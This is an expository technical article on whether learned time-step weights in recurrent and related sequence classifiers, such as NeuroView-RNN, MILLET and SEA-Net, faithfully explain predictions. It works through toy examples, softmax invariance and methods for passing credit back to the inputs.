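# Learned per-time-step weights as explanations for recurrent sequence models

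## How a recurrent model reads a sequence, and what a time-step weight claims

A recurrent model is a neural network that reads a sequence one time step at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. Such networks were the main tool for time-series modelling in the 2010s, according to *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026), and newer recurrent designs appear in current language models and forecasting systems. Often the model gives one answer for the whole sequence, such as a diagnosis from hospital records or the class of a sensor trace. A time-step weight is any learned number, or set of numbers, that the model or a separate explaining program attaches to one step. People usually draw the weights as a heat map along the time axis and read the dark patches as the moments that drove the answer, but this reading is only sometimes right.

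Doctors are one group who want such numbers. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies five models that take in 48 hours of intensive-care records, with more than 130 variables, and predict, among other things, whether the patient will die in hospital. Clinicians think in episodes that last for a while and involve several measurements, and separate scores for each variable at each time step do not show those episodes. This problem applies to all five models, though only one has a recurrent part.

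Engineers who work with sensors have a similar need. In *Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Oliva, Changoluisa and colleagues (2026) use a recurrent network to classify one-second windows of brain activity from 32 scalp electrodes. The network has to detect the P300, a rise in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees the image they are waiting for. Knowing which milliseconds the network relies on lets the researchers check it against neuroscience, and may let them build a cheaper device that processes less of the signal.

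### The update

At each time step t the model combines the new input x(t) with the summary it already has, the hidden state h(t−1), and computes a new hidden state:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), with h(0) = 0.

The function F is the same at every step. Oliva and colleagues use the simplest recurrent network, in which F multiplies the old state and the new input by learned matrices, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1.

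Suppose the hidden state is a single number and F, with no squeezing, halves the old state and adds the new input, so that h(t) = 0.5·h(t−1) + x(t). The readings 4, 0, 2 then produce the hidden states 4, 2 and 3. The second reading is zero, so the second hidden state, 2, is left over entirely from the first step. In general, as *MemKD* (2026) explains, unrolling the update makes h(t) a function of every input up to step t, so the hidden state at a time step is not a record of that step alone.

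Most recurrent models used in practice add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model recomputes at each step. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has one gate that sets how much of the old state goes into a candidate for the new one, and another that sets the blend of old state and candidate. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory cell, with an input gate for what enters the cell, a forget gate for what stays in it, and an output gate for what passes from the cell into the hidden state. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) write three leading recent designs (xLSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet) in one notation, in which each still has an input gate and a forget gate. Mamba-2 ties its two gates together, which makes it resemble a GRU.

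### Two ordinary readouts

The readout is the last part of the model, which turns hidden states into class scores. The usual one looks only at the final hidden state, f(x) = V·h(T), where T is the last step and V holds one row of learned weights per class. The other common one averages first: f(x) = V·(h(1) + … + h(T))/T. (Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, print the average as a plain sum, which changes only the scale.)

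Neither shows which steps mattered, because no entry of V corresponds to a time step. With the last-state readout, V weights the entries of the last state. In the toy example that state is the number 3, of which the first reading contributed 1 and the third contributed 2. The readings 12, 0, 0 or 0, 6, 0 would also have produced 3.

The average readout gives every step a fixed weight of 1/T, which training does not change. These equal weights do not mean that the inputs contribute equally. The hidden states 4, 2 and 3 again give an answer of 3 when averaged, but the first reading contributes 4, then 2, then 1 to their sum, or 7 of the total 9. The third reading contributes once, as 2. The first reading therefore supplies seven-ninths of the answer under the average readout and one third under the last-state readout, even though the hidden states are the same.

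Trained models show the same gap between equal weights and unequal influence. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) placed texts between irrelevant Wikipedia sentences and trained bidirectional LSTMs (pairs of networks, one reading forwards and one backwards) to classify them. On film reviews, with 10,000 training examples, the model that used only the final state of each direction reached 50.3% accuracy, about chance for two classes, while the model with an average readout reached 84.1%. In a topic-classification task, the researchers then replaced short runs of words with a marker for "unknown word" and measured how much the model's confidence changed. With the average readout, confidence changed most when the replaced words were in the middle, where the real text was, even though every hidden state had the same weight.

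Gradients, which measure how much the score would change if an input changed slightly, tend not to recover the missing information about early inputs from a last-state model. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) explains why. The gradient for an early input is a product with one factor for every step between that input and the last state. In an LSTM the size of each factor depends largely on the forget gate, so the product shrinks with distance. The paper tests this on sequences of 100 steps in which only one block of steps carried a signal. With the block between steps 30 and 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, but the overlap between its gradient map and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. High scores are hard to reach on this scale, and the paper's own modified LSTM scored only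 0.124. With the block in the first 30 steps, the map was just as empty, but the LSTM's accuracy was only 53.4%. It had hardly learned the signal, so the empty map is not evidence against gradients in that case.

### Three questions behind one heat map

A row of coloured cells under a time axis can pass for an answer to any of these:

- Which hidden states does the readout use?
- Which inputs changed this particular answer?
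- Which steps matter for a class in general?

A weight on h(t) describes only how the readout uses the hidden states, and it can describe even that imprecisely. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports that an LSTM's hidden states along a sequence tend to point in similar directions, so shuffling the weights among them produces much the same weighted sum.

To find out which inputs changed an answer, one has to examine the inputs themselves. The simplest method, called occlusion, sets an input to zero and measures the change in the score. In the toy example with the last-state readout, zeroing the first reading lowers the score from 3 to 2, and zeroing the third lowers it to 1. Zeroing the second changes nothing because it was already zero. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) tested occlusion and several rival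 methods on a task with a known right answer, in which an LSTM had to add two numbers placed at random positions in a longer sequence. Occlusion and three other methods gave almost all the credit to the two correct steps. Fewer methods passed when the task was subtraction, and the results come from a very small LSTM, with a hidden state of size one.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity from saliency. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if an input changed, and saliency is how much the input contributed to this prediction. The second toy reading has a sensitivity of 0.5, because a unit added there would be halved by the end of the sequence, but its saliency is zero.

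The most likely mistake is to read a weight on a hidden state as describing the input at the same position. Bastings and Filippova raise this objection to attention weights in particular, because the weighted states may already contain information from other inputs. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) shows how far that information can travel in a toy experiment with 40-position sequences, where a single key word marked the positive class. After long training with equal weights on all hidden states, the last hidden state held the strongest evidence for the class, wherever the key word had been. A high weight on that state would therefore not show that the last word mattered.

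Identifying which steps matter for a class in general calls for global weights, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every input, unlike per-input weights, which vary by sequence. Oliva and colleagues use both. They gave their network one learned weight for each of its 32 steps, where the original had used only the last step, and balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Those weights are global, so for one person's network they peak at about 375–500 and 750–900 milliseconds in every window. For single windows, the researchers compute a separate relevance for every electrode and step by multiplying the gradient by the input.

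Global weights make most sense where a given step means the same thing in every sequence. That is true of the brain recordings, because each window starts when an image appears. It is much less true of hospital records, where one patient may be in crisis ten hours after admission while another is stable. Even with the brain recordings, the curves differ from person to person after averaging over 400 trained networks for each, so "in general" there applies only to one person.

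### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map can be wrong and still look convincing, even when it is clear what question it is meant to answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

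The brain-recording weights show how an explanation could look implausible and still be faithful. The peak at 375–500 milliseconds fits the textbook P300, and Oliva and colleagues take the match as confirmation that the network has found it. The peak at 750–900 milliseconds is harder to explain. It might reflect later stages of visual processing. But the experimenters showed a new image every 400 milliseconds, so each one-second window also contains the start of the response to the next image, and a P300 there would be a good clue that the current image was not the target. In that case the later peak would be faithful to the network, even though it resulted from how the researchers divided the data. Likewise, the earlier peak's match with the P300 is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because a person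 who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

One can instead treat the heat map as a claim and test it on the model. A removal test takes out the steps that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If removing random steps changes the output as much, the ranking has failed. In *T-MoXAI* (2026), masking the three top-ranked visits in fertility treatment records lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, by 0.042, compared with 0.027 for three random visits. The ranking did better than chance, but masking random visits still produced almost two-thirds of the drop.

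Yeo and colleagues measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. They test faithfulness by removal, and for plausibility they check whether the highlighted measurements coincide with high values of SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. Separating the two is good practice, but it does not settle what faithfulness is. The model's reasoning cannot be observed directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several ways of measuring it that are not equivalent.

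### Where the weights come from

There are four main sources of time-step weights.

- Fixed readout weights: training gives every time step its own weights in the readout, as in the NeuroView-RNN design of Barberan and colleagues.
- Attention: the model computes a non-negative weight for each hidden state from the input itself, and the weights over all steps sum to one.
- Fitted masks: a separate program takes a finished model and searches for numbers between 0 and 1 that say how much of each input value to keep.
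- Gates: the model's own gates set how much of each step enters the hidden state and how much stays, and *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) shows that in a simplified LSTM they amount to weights on the earlier inputs.

Only the fixed readout weights are global. Readout weights and attention weights apply to hidden states, masks apply to inputs, and gates apply to the transition from one hidden state to the next. Masks are added from outside the model after training. The other three take part in the model's computation, and people often call models with such parts inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that inherent interpretability is also only a claim until someone has checked it, and that built-in weights should face the same tests as an explanation fitted after training.

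## Giving each time step its own readout weights

One way to get weights for every time step is to build them into the readout. NeuroView-RNN (Barberan et al.) keeps the recurrent part of an ordinary model, which can be a simple recurrent network, a GRU or an LSTM, and replaces the usual readout with a linear classifier that takes every hidden state as input.

### From hidden states to class scores

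The computation has four steps.

1. Run the recurrent part over the whole sequence and keep all T hidden states, each of which is a vector of n numbers.
2. Apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The result for step t is q(t).
3. Join q(1) to q(T) end to end into one vector of n × T numbers.
4. Multiply that vector by a matrix of learned weights, which gives a score for each of the d classes. The highest score decides the answer.

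The matrix has one block, V(t), for each time step, so the multiplication is also a sum over steps:

f(x) = V(1)ᵀq(1) + V(2)ᵀq(2) + … + V(T)ᵀq(T)

If training gives some class the weights 0.5, 0 and −1 in the toy model with hidden states 4, 2 and 3, the score of that class is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. Apart from the ReLU, both ordinary readouts are special cases of this sum. The weights 0, 0 and 1 give the last-state readout, and a weight of one third at every step gives the average.

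Since q(t) has no negative entries, a positive weight can only raise the score of its class and a negative weight can only lower it. Barberan and colleagues average the n weights that a class has at each step and plot the averages over time, with one curve per class. The average can be misleading because large weights of opposite sign cancel out.

NeuroView-RNN trains its recurrent part and classifier together from scratch, so someone who already has a trained LSTM cannot use it to explain that model and would have to train and explain a replacement. One could attach the new classifier to the hidden states of a trained network, but Barberan and colleagues expect this to be less accurate because only the linear classifier would be learning.

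### The price in weights

The readout needs n × T × d weights. Rock, one of the datasets in the paper, has 2,844 steps and 4 classes, so with 64 hidden units the readout has 64 × 2,844 × 4 = 728,064 weights, compared with 256 for a last-state readout. The GRU that feeds the readout has only about 13,000 parameters, so nearly all of the model's weights are in the readout. All the models still ran on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

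The difficulty is that the training sets are small. Rock, from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series for comparing classifiers, has 20 training sequences. *Timage* (2019) reports that Chinatown also has 20, ten for each of its two classes. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) gives 390 for Adiac, which has 37 classes, and 30 for CBF, which has three. With 128 hidden units, the Adiac readout has 833,536 weights, or more than 2,000 for every training sequence.

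A single class in Rock has 182,016 weights. With the hidden states fixed, each training sequence supplies one equation for the score those weights must produce, and twenty equations cannot determine 182,016 unknowns. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give exactly the same scores on every training sequence, and their curves over time can look quite different. The set that training reaches depends partly on where it started (the curves changed when Barberan and colleagues changed the initial values of the recurrent part).

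The classifier can still work on new data, since large networks often generalise well with far more weights than examples. But with that many weights, high accuracy is not evidence that the data would have supported only this curve.

### Accuracy

Barberan and colleagues compared their three NeuroView models with six ordinary ones on 20 UCR datasets. The ordinary models were two versions each of a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, one with a last-state readout and one with an average readout. The best NeuroView model beat the best ordinary model on 14 datasets, tied on three and lost on three by at most 1.3 percentage points. Some wins were large, including those on Adiac (74.68% accuracy against 49.61%) and Chlorine Concentration (83.95% against 60.1%).

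Each of these figures is the best result from three hidden sizes (32, 64 and 128). The paper mentions no validation set, so the size appears to have been chosen by test accuracy, which inflates the results for all the models, including the ordinary ones. The effect can be considerable on small datasets. On Rock, the NeuroView GRU scored 68%, 70% and 76% at the three sizes, but the test set has only 50 sequences, so each sequence changes accuracy by two percentage points.

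The choice of size cannot explain the bigger gaps, though. The appendix gives results for every size, and the worst of the nine NeuroView models beat the best of the 18 ordinary ones on 10 of the 20 datasets.

The source of the gain is less clear. Some of the ordinary models had barely learned the task. On Chinatown, the simple recurrent network with a last-state readout reached 74.34% accuracy, while always predicting the most common class would score 72.5% (250 of the 345 test sequences). A linear classifier with separate weights for each position might also do well on the raw values, without any recurrent part. The paper does not test one, so its results cannot show how much the hidden states add.

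Results on the archive are a doubtful guide to how a model would do in practice. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced its datasets to their origins and found several with flawed test splits, or with tasks that differ from the one the data was collected for. They also question the archive's many sequences ordered by something other than time, such as spectra and outlines of shapes. In Rock, for example, a "time step" is a wavelength of light, and in Adiac it is a point on the outline of a microscopic alga.

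The new readout did slightly worse than the ordinary one on film reviews. With Word2Vec, a standard way of turning words into vectors, the NeuroView GRU scored 90.12% and an ordinary GRU 91.87%. The gap was about the same with two other kinds of word vector.

On UCF11, a set of short videos of human actions, the NeuroView LSTM reached 78.3%, against 72.4% for the ordinary LSTM. The 5.9-point gap could come from the readout over time or from either of two other differences. Both models process the frames with a convolutional network, but only the NeuroView classifier receives that network's units as well as the hidden states. The NeuroView models also used a learning rate ten times higher.

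### What the curves showed

Chinatown has 24 time steps, and the curves for its two classes are nearly mirror images. Barberan and colleagues read the curves as showing that steps 4 to 7 matter most for one class and steps 0 to 3 for the other. With two classes, however, each training sequence changes the two classes' weights by equal and opposite amounts. Only the starting values of the weights keep the curves from being exact mirror images, so the second curve adds almost no information to the first.

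Fungi has 18 classes and 201 time steps. The paper compares the classes by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. Class 5 is close to class 16 and far from class 9. Barberan and colleagues suggest that this would explain why the model might mistake a class 5 sequence for class 9. One would expect the reverse, since classes with similar weights get similar scores and are easier to confuse. The paper does not list the model's actual mistakes, but its accuracy of 98.92% amounts to only two errors in 186 test sequences.

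For Chlorine Concentration, the curves of the simple network, the GRU and the LSTM all rise over the last few steps but disagree in the middle. The three models were trained separately and had test accuracies between 72% and 84%, so they may have been using different parts of the signal. The curves could also disagree because having so many weights leaves them loosely constrained.

The design extends to stacked recurrent networks, where each layer takes the hidden states of the layer below as input. The classifier then has weights for every layer at every step. On Rock, the layers had different weight curves, although the weights for the early steps were close to zero in models with two or more layers. Adding layers did not improve accuracy, which stayed at 76% for one to four layers.

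A bidirectional network gives each step two sets of weights, one for the forward reading and one for the backward reading. Barberan and colleagues ask whether the two sets would be symmetrical. They write in the text that the two directions do not share the same priorities, but in the figure caption they write that the two look "very similar". They trained only one model and give no number for the similarity, so readers cannot decide between the two statements.

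For the film reviews, the paper examines the words at the ten positions with the largest weights in the five highest-scoring reviews for each class. Many were pronouns and prepositions, but others included "bad", "dodgy", "unpleasant" and "pointless" for the negative class, and "mature", "happy", "perfect" and "top" for the positive one. This is weak evidence that the largest weights correspond to sentiment, because the reviews a model scores as most negative are likely to contain negative words throughout, and the paper does not check ten low-weight positions in the same reviews. The weights also apply to hidden states, not to the words themselves.

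### A weight tied to position 437

The main limitation of fixed weights is clear in the film reviews. Every review shares the same weights at position 437, where the word may be "the" in one review and "dreadful" in the next. Training finds the weights that work best on average, so they cannot reflect that "dreadful" matters at position 437 in one review and at position 12 in another. If the weights at 437 are useful at all, it is probably because the hidden state there summarises the review so far, in which case they reveal little about the 437th word.

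Signals that line up from one sequence to the next do not have this problem. The 24 steps of Chinatown are the hours of a day of pedestrian counts, so step 4 is the same hour in every sequence. In a spectrum, a given position is always the same wavelength. The brain recordings of Oliva and colleagues are also aligned, and their single weight per step applies the same idea with far fewer weights, but it weights every entry of a hidden state equally. Even aligned signals have to match closely, because an event that occurs ten steps late is read with weights that training fitted to something else.

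Sequences of different lengths are a further difficulty because the classifier needs exactly n × T inputs. Barberan and colleagues cut every review off at 1,000 words and pad shorter ones with zeros, and they attribute the small loss of accuracy to this padding. Padding also affects what the weights mean, because a recurrent model keeps updating its hidden state when its input is zero. If the toy sequence 4, 0, 2 continues with two zeros, the hidden state goes from 3 to 1.5 and then 0.75, and the classifier multiplies these last two values by the weights for steps 4 and 5. With the zeros at the end, the late weights in the review model act mostly on fading summaries of reviews that have already ended. A large weight at position 900 might reflect the length of the review or the overall impression it left, even if the review has no word at that position.

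Barberan and colleagues present their curves as an advance on attention and masks. They object that attention weights in earlier bidirectional models do not show what each direction contributes, and that a mask fitted to a deep GRU in chemistry gives too little detail about its layers. Both are reasonable objections to what the methods report. But they did not run either method on their own data, so they offer no evidence that readout weights are more faithful than attention or masks.

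### One classifier for every time point

Later work has mostly dropped separate weights for each position but still computes a class score at each step. The main example is MILLET, introduced in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023). In multiple-instance learning, items are grouped into "bags", and only the bags have labels. MILLET treats the whole series as a bag and each time point as an item. It learns only from the label of the series, but it has to produce class scores for every time point in the process.

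An ordinary convolutional classifier computes a feature vector z(t) for each time point, averages these vectors, and multiplies the average by a weight matrix W. The simplest version of MILLET multiplies each z(t) by W first and then averages the resulting scores. Both orders give the same class scores because multiplication by W is linear, but MILLET's order also gives a score for each time point. The same reordering works for a recurrent model that averages its hidden states h(t) over T time steps and multiplies the average by a readout matrix V. Each h(t) then adds V·h(t)/T to the class scores.

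The version that Early and colleagues recommend adds a small network that computes a number a(t) between 0 and 1 from each feature vector:

f(x) = (a(1)·W·z(1) + … + a(T)·W·z(T)) / T

A time point contributes strongly only if a(t) is high and the classifier's evidence there is strong. Early and colleagues call a(t) attention, although its values need not sum to one. The addition makes the models at most 0.4% larger. W is the same for all time points, so its size does not depend on series length, and the scores can highlight an event wherever it occurs.

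On a dataset of household electricity use, for instance, spikes above a certain level counted towards "tumble dryer". When similar spikes appeared in a washing machine's trace, they counted against "washing machine", though the model still classified the trace correctly.

MILLET's feature extractors are convolutional, and neither its paper nor the follow-up described below tests a recurrent one. A convolutional feature vector depends on a limited window around its time point, whereas a recurrent hidden state can depend on everything before it. A high score at one time point is therefore better evidence about nearby inputs in a convolutional model than in a recurrent one.

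Padding caused a problem here too. Convolutional networks usually add zeros to both ends of a series, and Early and colleagues found that this biased their models towards the start and end. Repeating the first and last values instead reduced this bias.

WebTraffic, an artificial dataset of 1,008-step series, was built to check the explanations against a known answer. Nine of its ten classes have a signature, such as a peak or a stretch of noise, inserted at a random place. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well an explanation ranks the signature's time points above the others. With the strongest feature extractor, MILLET scored 0.704 and SHAP, a general-purpose method that repeatedly hides parts of the input, scored 0.259. MILLET did no better on this measure than class activation mapping, which scored 0.707 using the weights of an ordinary averaging model in essentially the way described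 above.

Its accuracy gains were small too. With the same feature extractor, average accuracy across 85 UCR datasets rose from 0.853 to 0.856. Unlike the NeuroView paper, this one compares its method with attention. A version that reported only a(t), with no class scores, did far worse in a removal test on the UCR data. Early and colleagues attribute this to its giving one ranking for all classes.

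*MIHT* (2026), which builds a decision tree on the multiple-instance idea, argues that methods that first extract features with a deep network, as these do, offer little interpretability. It also notes that the more popular approach is to cut the series into shorter stretches and treat each as an item. Multiple-instance methods in general suit series of different lengths, whereas NeuroView-RNN has to pad them.

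### Current results

Rehman and Mondal (2026) designed SEA-Net, the newest model in this family, for small devices. It has 41,324 parameters, about a tenth as many as MILLET. Its score for each class averages only the 10% of time points with the most evidence for that class, so a long background does not dilute a short signature. On WebTraffic, it reached an accuracy of 0.931 and a ranking score of 0.765, compared with 0.888 and 0.681 for a MILLET model trained in the same way. Rehman and Mondal developed the design on WebTraffic, which is also the only dataset where they could check explanations against a known answer.

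On the 85 UCR datasets, SEA-Net averaged 0.810. MILLET averaged 0.827 in the re-run and 0.845 in its published results. The re-run stopped after at most 400 passes through the training data, while the original allowed 1,500, which may explain much of the gap between MILLET's two averages. On WebTraffic, MILLET reached 0.918 with the longer schedule, close to the published 0.924.

The longer schedule also exposed a fault in AOPCR, a common removal score that adds up how far the predicted class's score falls as the top-ranked time points are removed. With more training, MILLET's AOPCR rose from 2.5 to 12.1, while its ranking score against the known answer fell from 0.681 to 0.643. Rehman and Mondal explain that a model trained for longer produces larger class scores, so every removal causes a larger drop, even if the ranking has not improved. AOPCR values therefore cannot be compared between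 models trained in different ways.

No study has compared NeuroView-RNN with these models in the same experiment, but published accuracies for both are available on several of the same datasets. The table gives accuracies for eleven of these datasets, in per cent. The two recurrent columns show the best test-set result among several models, while the other two show averages over repeated runs, so the comparison favours the recurrent models.

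| Dataset | Best ordinary recurrent model | Best NeuroView model | MILLET, as published | SEA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 49.6 | 74.7 | 83.2 | 73.3 |
| CBF | 99.8 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Chlorine Concentration | 60.1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 68.1 |
| Ham | 81.9 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Haptics | 44.5 | 47.1 | 52.4 | 46.4 |
| Herring | 68.8 | 73.4 | 57.8 | 64.1 |
| Insect Wingbeat | 49.3 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
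| Meat | 86.7 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 85.6 |
| Plane | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Synthetic Control | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Wine | 79.6 | 100 | 81.9 | 50.0 |

MILLET is ahead of NeuroView-RNN on five datasets, behind on four and level on two. The most striking results are on Wine, where eight of the nine NeuroView models scored above 98% and SEA-Net did no better than guessing between two classes. The Wine sequences are spectra, so each position has the same meaning in every sequence, and separate weights for each position should help most with data of this kind. But Meat also consists of spectra, and MILLET has a slight lead on it.

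## Turning weights into contributions

Barberan and colleagues plot the weights of their readout, whereas MILLET shows how much each time step adds to a class score. The choice matters because weights and contributions can rank the same time steps in opposite orders.

### A worked example

In a readout with three time steps and two hidden units, each step's contribution to the score of one class, A, is the sum of weight times activation over the hidden units.

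| Step | Weights for class A | Activations | Mean weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.40 |

At step 1, for example, the contribution is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04. Step 1 ranks first by mean weight and step 3 last, but step 3 contributes 0.40 of the total score of 0.64 and step 1 almost nothing. The large weight at step 1 multiplies an activation close to zero. The two weights at step 3 cancel when averaged, but not in the score, because they multiply very different activations. A step's mean weight is proportional to what the step would contribute if all its activations were 1, which is rarely true of real inputs.

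The weights alone do not explain the classification, although Barberan and colleagues argue that they do because all the classes share the same activations for any given input. The classes do share them, but changing the activations can still change which class wins. Suppose a rival class, B, has the same weights as A at steps 1 and 2, and (−0.5, 0.5) at step 3. The first two steps add 0.04 and 0.20 to both scores, while step 3 adds 0.40 to A and −0.40 to B. A wins by 0.64 to −0.16, and the whole gap of 0.80 comes from step 3. Swapping the two activations at step 3, to 0.1 and 0.9, makes B win by 0.80, even though the weights are the same and the classes still share their activations.

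Plotting mean weights would hide all of this, because both classes have means of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0. Their curves would coincide, and both would be zero at the only step that determines the answer.

### Only differences between classes count

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(f(i)) / (exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(d)))

Adding the same vector u to every class's weights at step t changes every score by the same amount, c = uᵀq(t). The factor exp(c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the probabilities do not change.

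In the example, adding (1, 1) to both classes' weights at step 1 raises that step's contribution to A from 0.04 to 0.64, making it the largest of the three. The scores become 1.24 and 0.44, but A's score is still 0.80 higher, so its probability stays at 69%. A contribution to a single class score can therefore be as misleading as a weight. The differences between the two classes' contributions, which are 0, 0 and 0.80, stay the same whatever vector one adds to both classes' weights.

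With more than two classes, the obvious choice is to compare the predicted class with the runner-up, although one can also subtract the average over all classes. A two-class model that outputs a single score doesn't require this choice, because its score is already a difference between the two classes.

### Why two-class weights mirror each other

The same property of softmax shapes the weights during training. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For one training sequence, the gradient for class i's weights at step t is

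(p(i) − y(i)) · q(t),

where y(i) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1, and so do the values y(i), so the gradients of all the classes sum to zero. With two classes, anything that training adds to one class's weights it subtracts from the other's, and the sum of the two stays where it was before training. The starting weights are normally small random numbers that largely cancel in an average over hidden units. The two curves of mean weights therefore come out as near mirror images on any data, even if the labels are random.

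*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) proves a general form of this result for training in very small steps. It also shows that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, makes the sum shrink exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the data. Sums measured in the last layer of an image classifier closely followed the predicted curves. Barberan and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent size. With two classes, the paired gradients are always the same size, so Adam's updates are still equal and opposite. With three or more classes, the rescaling can stop the updates from summing to zero.

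The two Chinatown curves mirror each other for this reason. High activations at steps 4 to 7 raise the score of one class and lower that of the other by about the same amount, so these steps matter about equally for both.

Classes A and B have the same weights at steps 1 and 2, so their weights are not mirror images. Subtracting the two classes' average weights from each class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. A's weights become (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), and B's are the same with the signs reversed. The weights now show that only step 3 separates the classes.

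### Contribution relative to what?

Weight times activation measures a contribution relative to an activation of zero, which is not always the right comparison. If the activations at step 3 were 0.9 and 0.1 in every sequence, the 0.80 would be a constant advantage for A and would not reflect anything specific to this sequence.

A common alternative is the Shapley value, which adds the parts of an input in every possible order and averages the change each part makes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a linear model, one version of the Shapley value equals the weight times the input's difference from its average. Suppose the average activations at step 3 are 0.7 and 0.3. The weights of A minus those of B are (1, −1), so step 3 contributes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40 to the gap. The other 0.40 is what step 3 would have added to A's lead over B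 in an average sequence.

A large contribution also does not prove that a step carries information about the class. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives a hypothetical case with two measurements. One equals the quantity to predict minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. Adding them gives a perfect prediction, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the quantity. The second weight still describes the model correctly, because adding the second measurement cancels the noise in the first. The study therefore computes each measurement's covariance with the prediction, which is close to zero for the pure noise.

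### From hidden states back to inputs

These contributions all belong to hidden states. For example, suppose a recurrent model computes h(t) = 0.9·h(t−1) + x(t), and its readout uses only the last hidden state, with a weight of 1. For inputs 1, 0, 0, the hidden states are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the output is 0.81. Weight times activation credits all of it to step 3, but the input at step 3 was zero and the whole 0.81 came from the input at step 1.

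In a linear model like this one, the credit can go back to the inputs exactly. If the readout has a weight v(t) for each step and the model keeps a fraction a of its state, the effective weight on input s is

w(s) = v(s) + a·v(s+1) + a²·v(s+2) + … + a^(T−s)·v(T),

and the input contributes w(s)·x(s). It is easiest to work backwards, starting with w(T) = v(T) and then using w(s) = v(s) + a·w(s+1). In the example this gives w(1) = 0.81, as it should.

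The effective weights on the inputs can be very different from the readout weights. With readout weights of 0, −0.9 and 1, the same inputs produce contributions of −0.81 from the second hidden state and 0.81 from the third, which would appear as two strong bands on a heat map. But the effective weights on the inputs are 0, 0 and 1. The readout uses the second hidden state to subtract what the model has carried over, leaving only the third input, so that hidden state has the same role as the noise measurement.

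When the states are vectors and the update is h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t), the contribution of input s is a sum over all the hidden states it reaches:

Σ v(t)ᵀ · A(t)·A(t−1)·…·A(s+1) · B(s) · x(s), for t from s to T.

For t = s there are no A matrices in the product.

*Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) presents a recurrent network for which a formula of this kind is exact. The network's update has no nonlinearity, and each input character selects its own matrix and constant vector. The network matched an LSTM with the same limit on parameters at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text (1.58 bits per character against 1.59, where lower is better), but it was clearly worse on a larger benchmark (1.36 against 1.1). In one example, the network has read "annual reve". Based on the contributions from "reve" alone, the most likely next character is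 "r", as in "reverse". Adding the contributions from "annual" changes the prediction to "n", as in "revenue".

Even this exact split involves a choice about how to assign credit. Each letter's contribution is multiplied by the matrices of all the later letters, so it would change if those letters changed, but the formula attributes it entirely to the earlier letter.

The same issue arises in Mamba, a newer recurrent model. *MambaLRP* (2024) describes its update, which has the form above with matrices that the model computes from the input. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes passing credit through this recurrence as unproblematic because it is linear once the matrices are held fixed. The recurrence is linear in that case, but holding the matrices fixed leaves out any effect an input has by changing them. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for an image model of this type, explains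 the difference between a class score and its value for a reference input. It separates the part carried over in the state from the part added by new input until the two paths merge.

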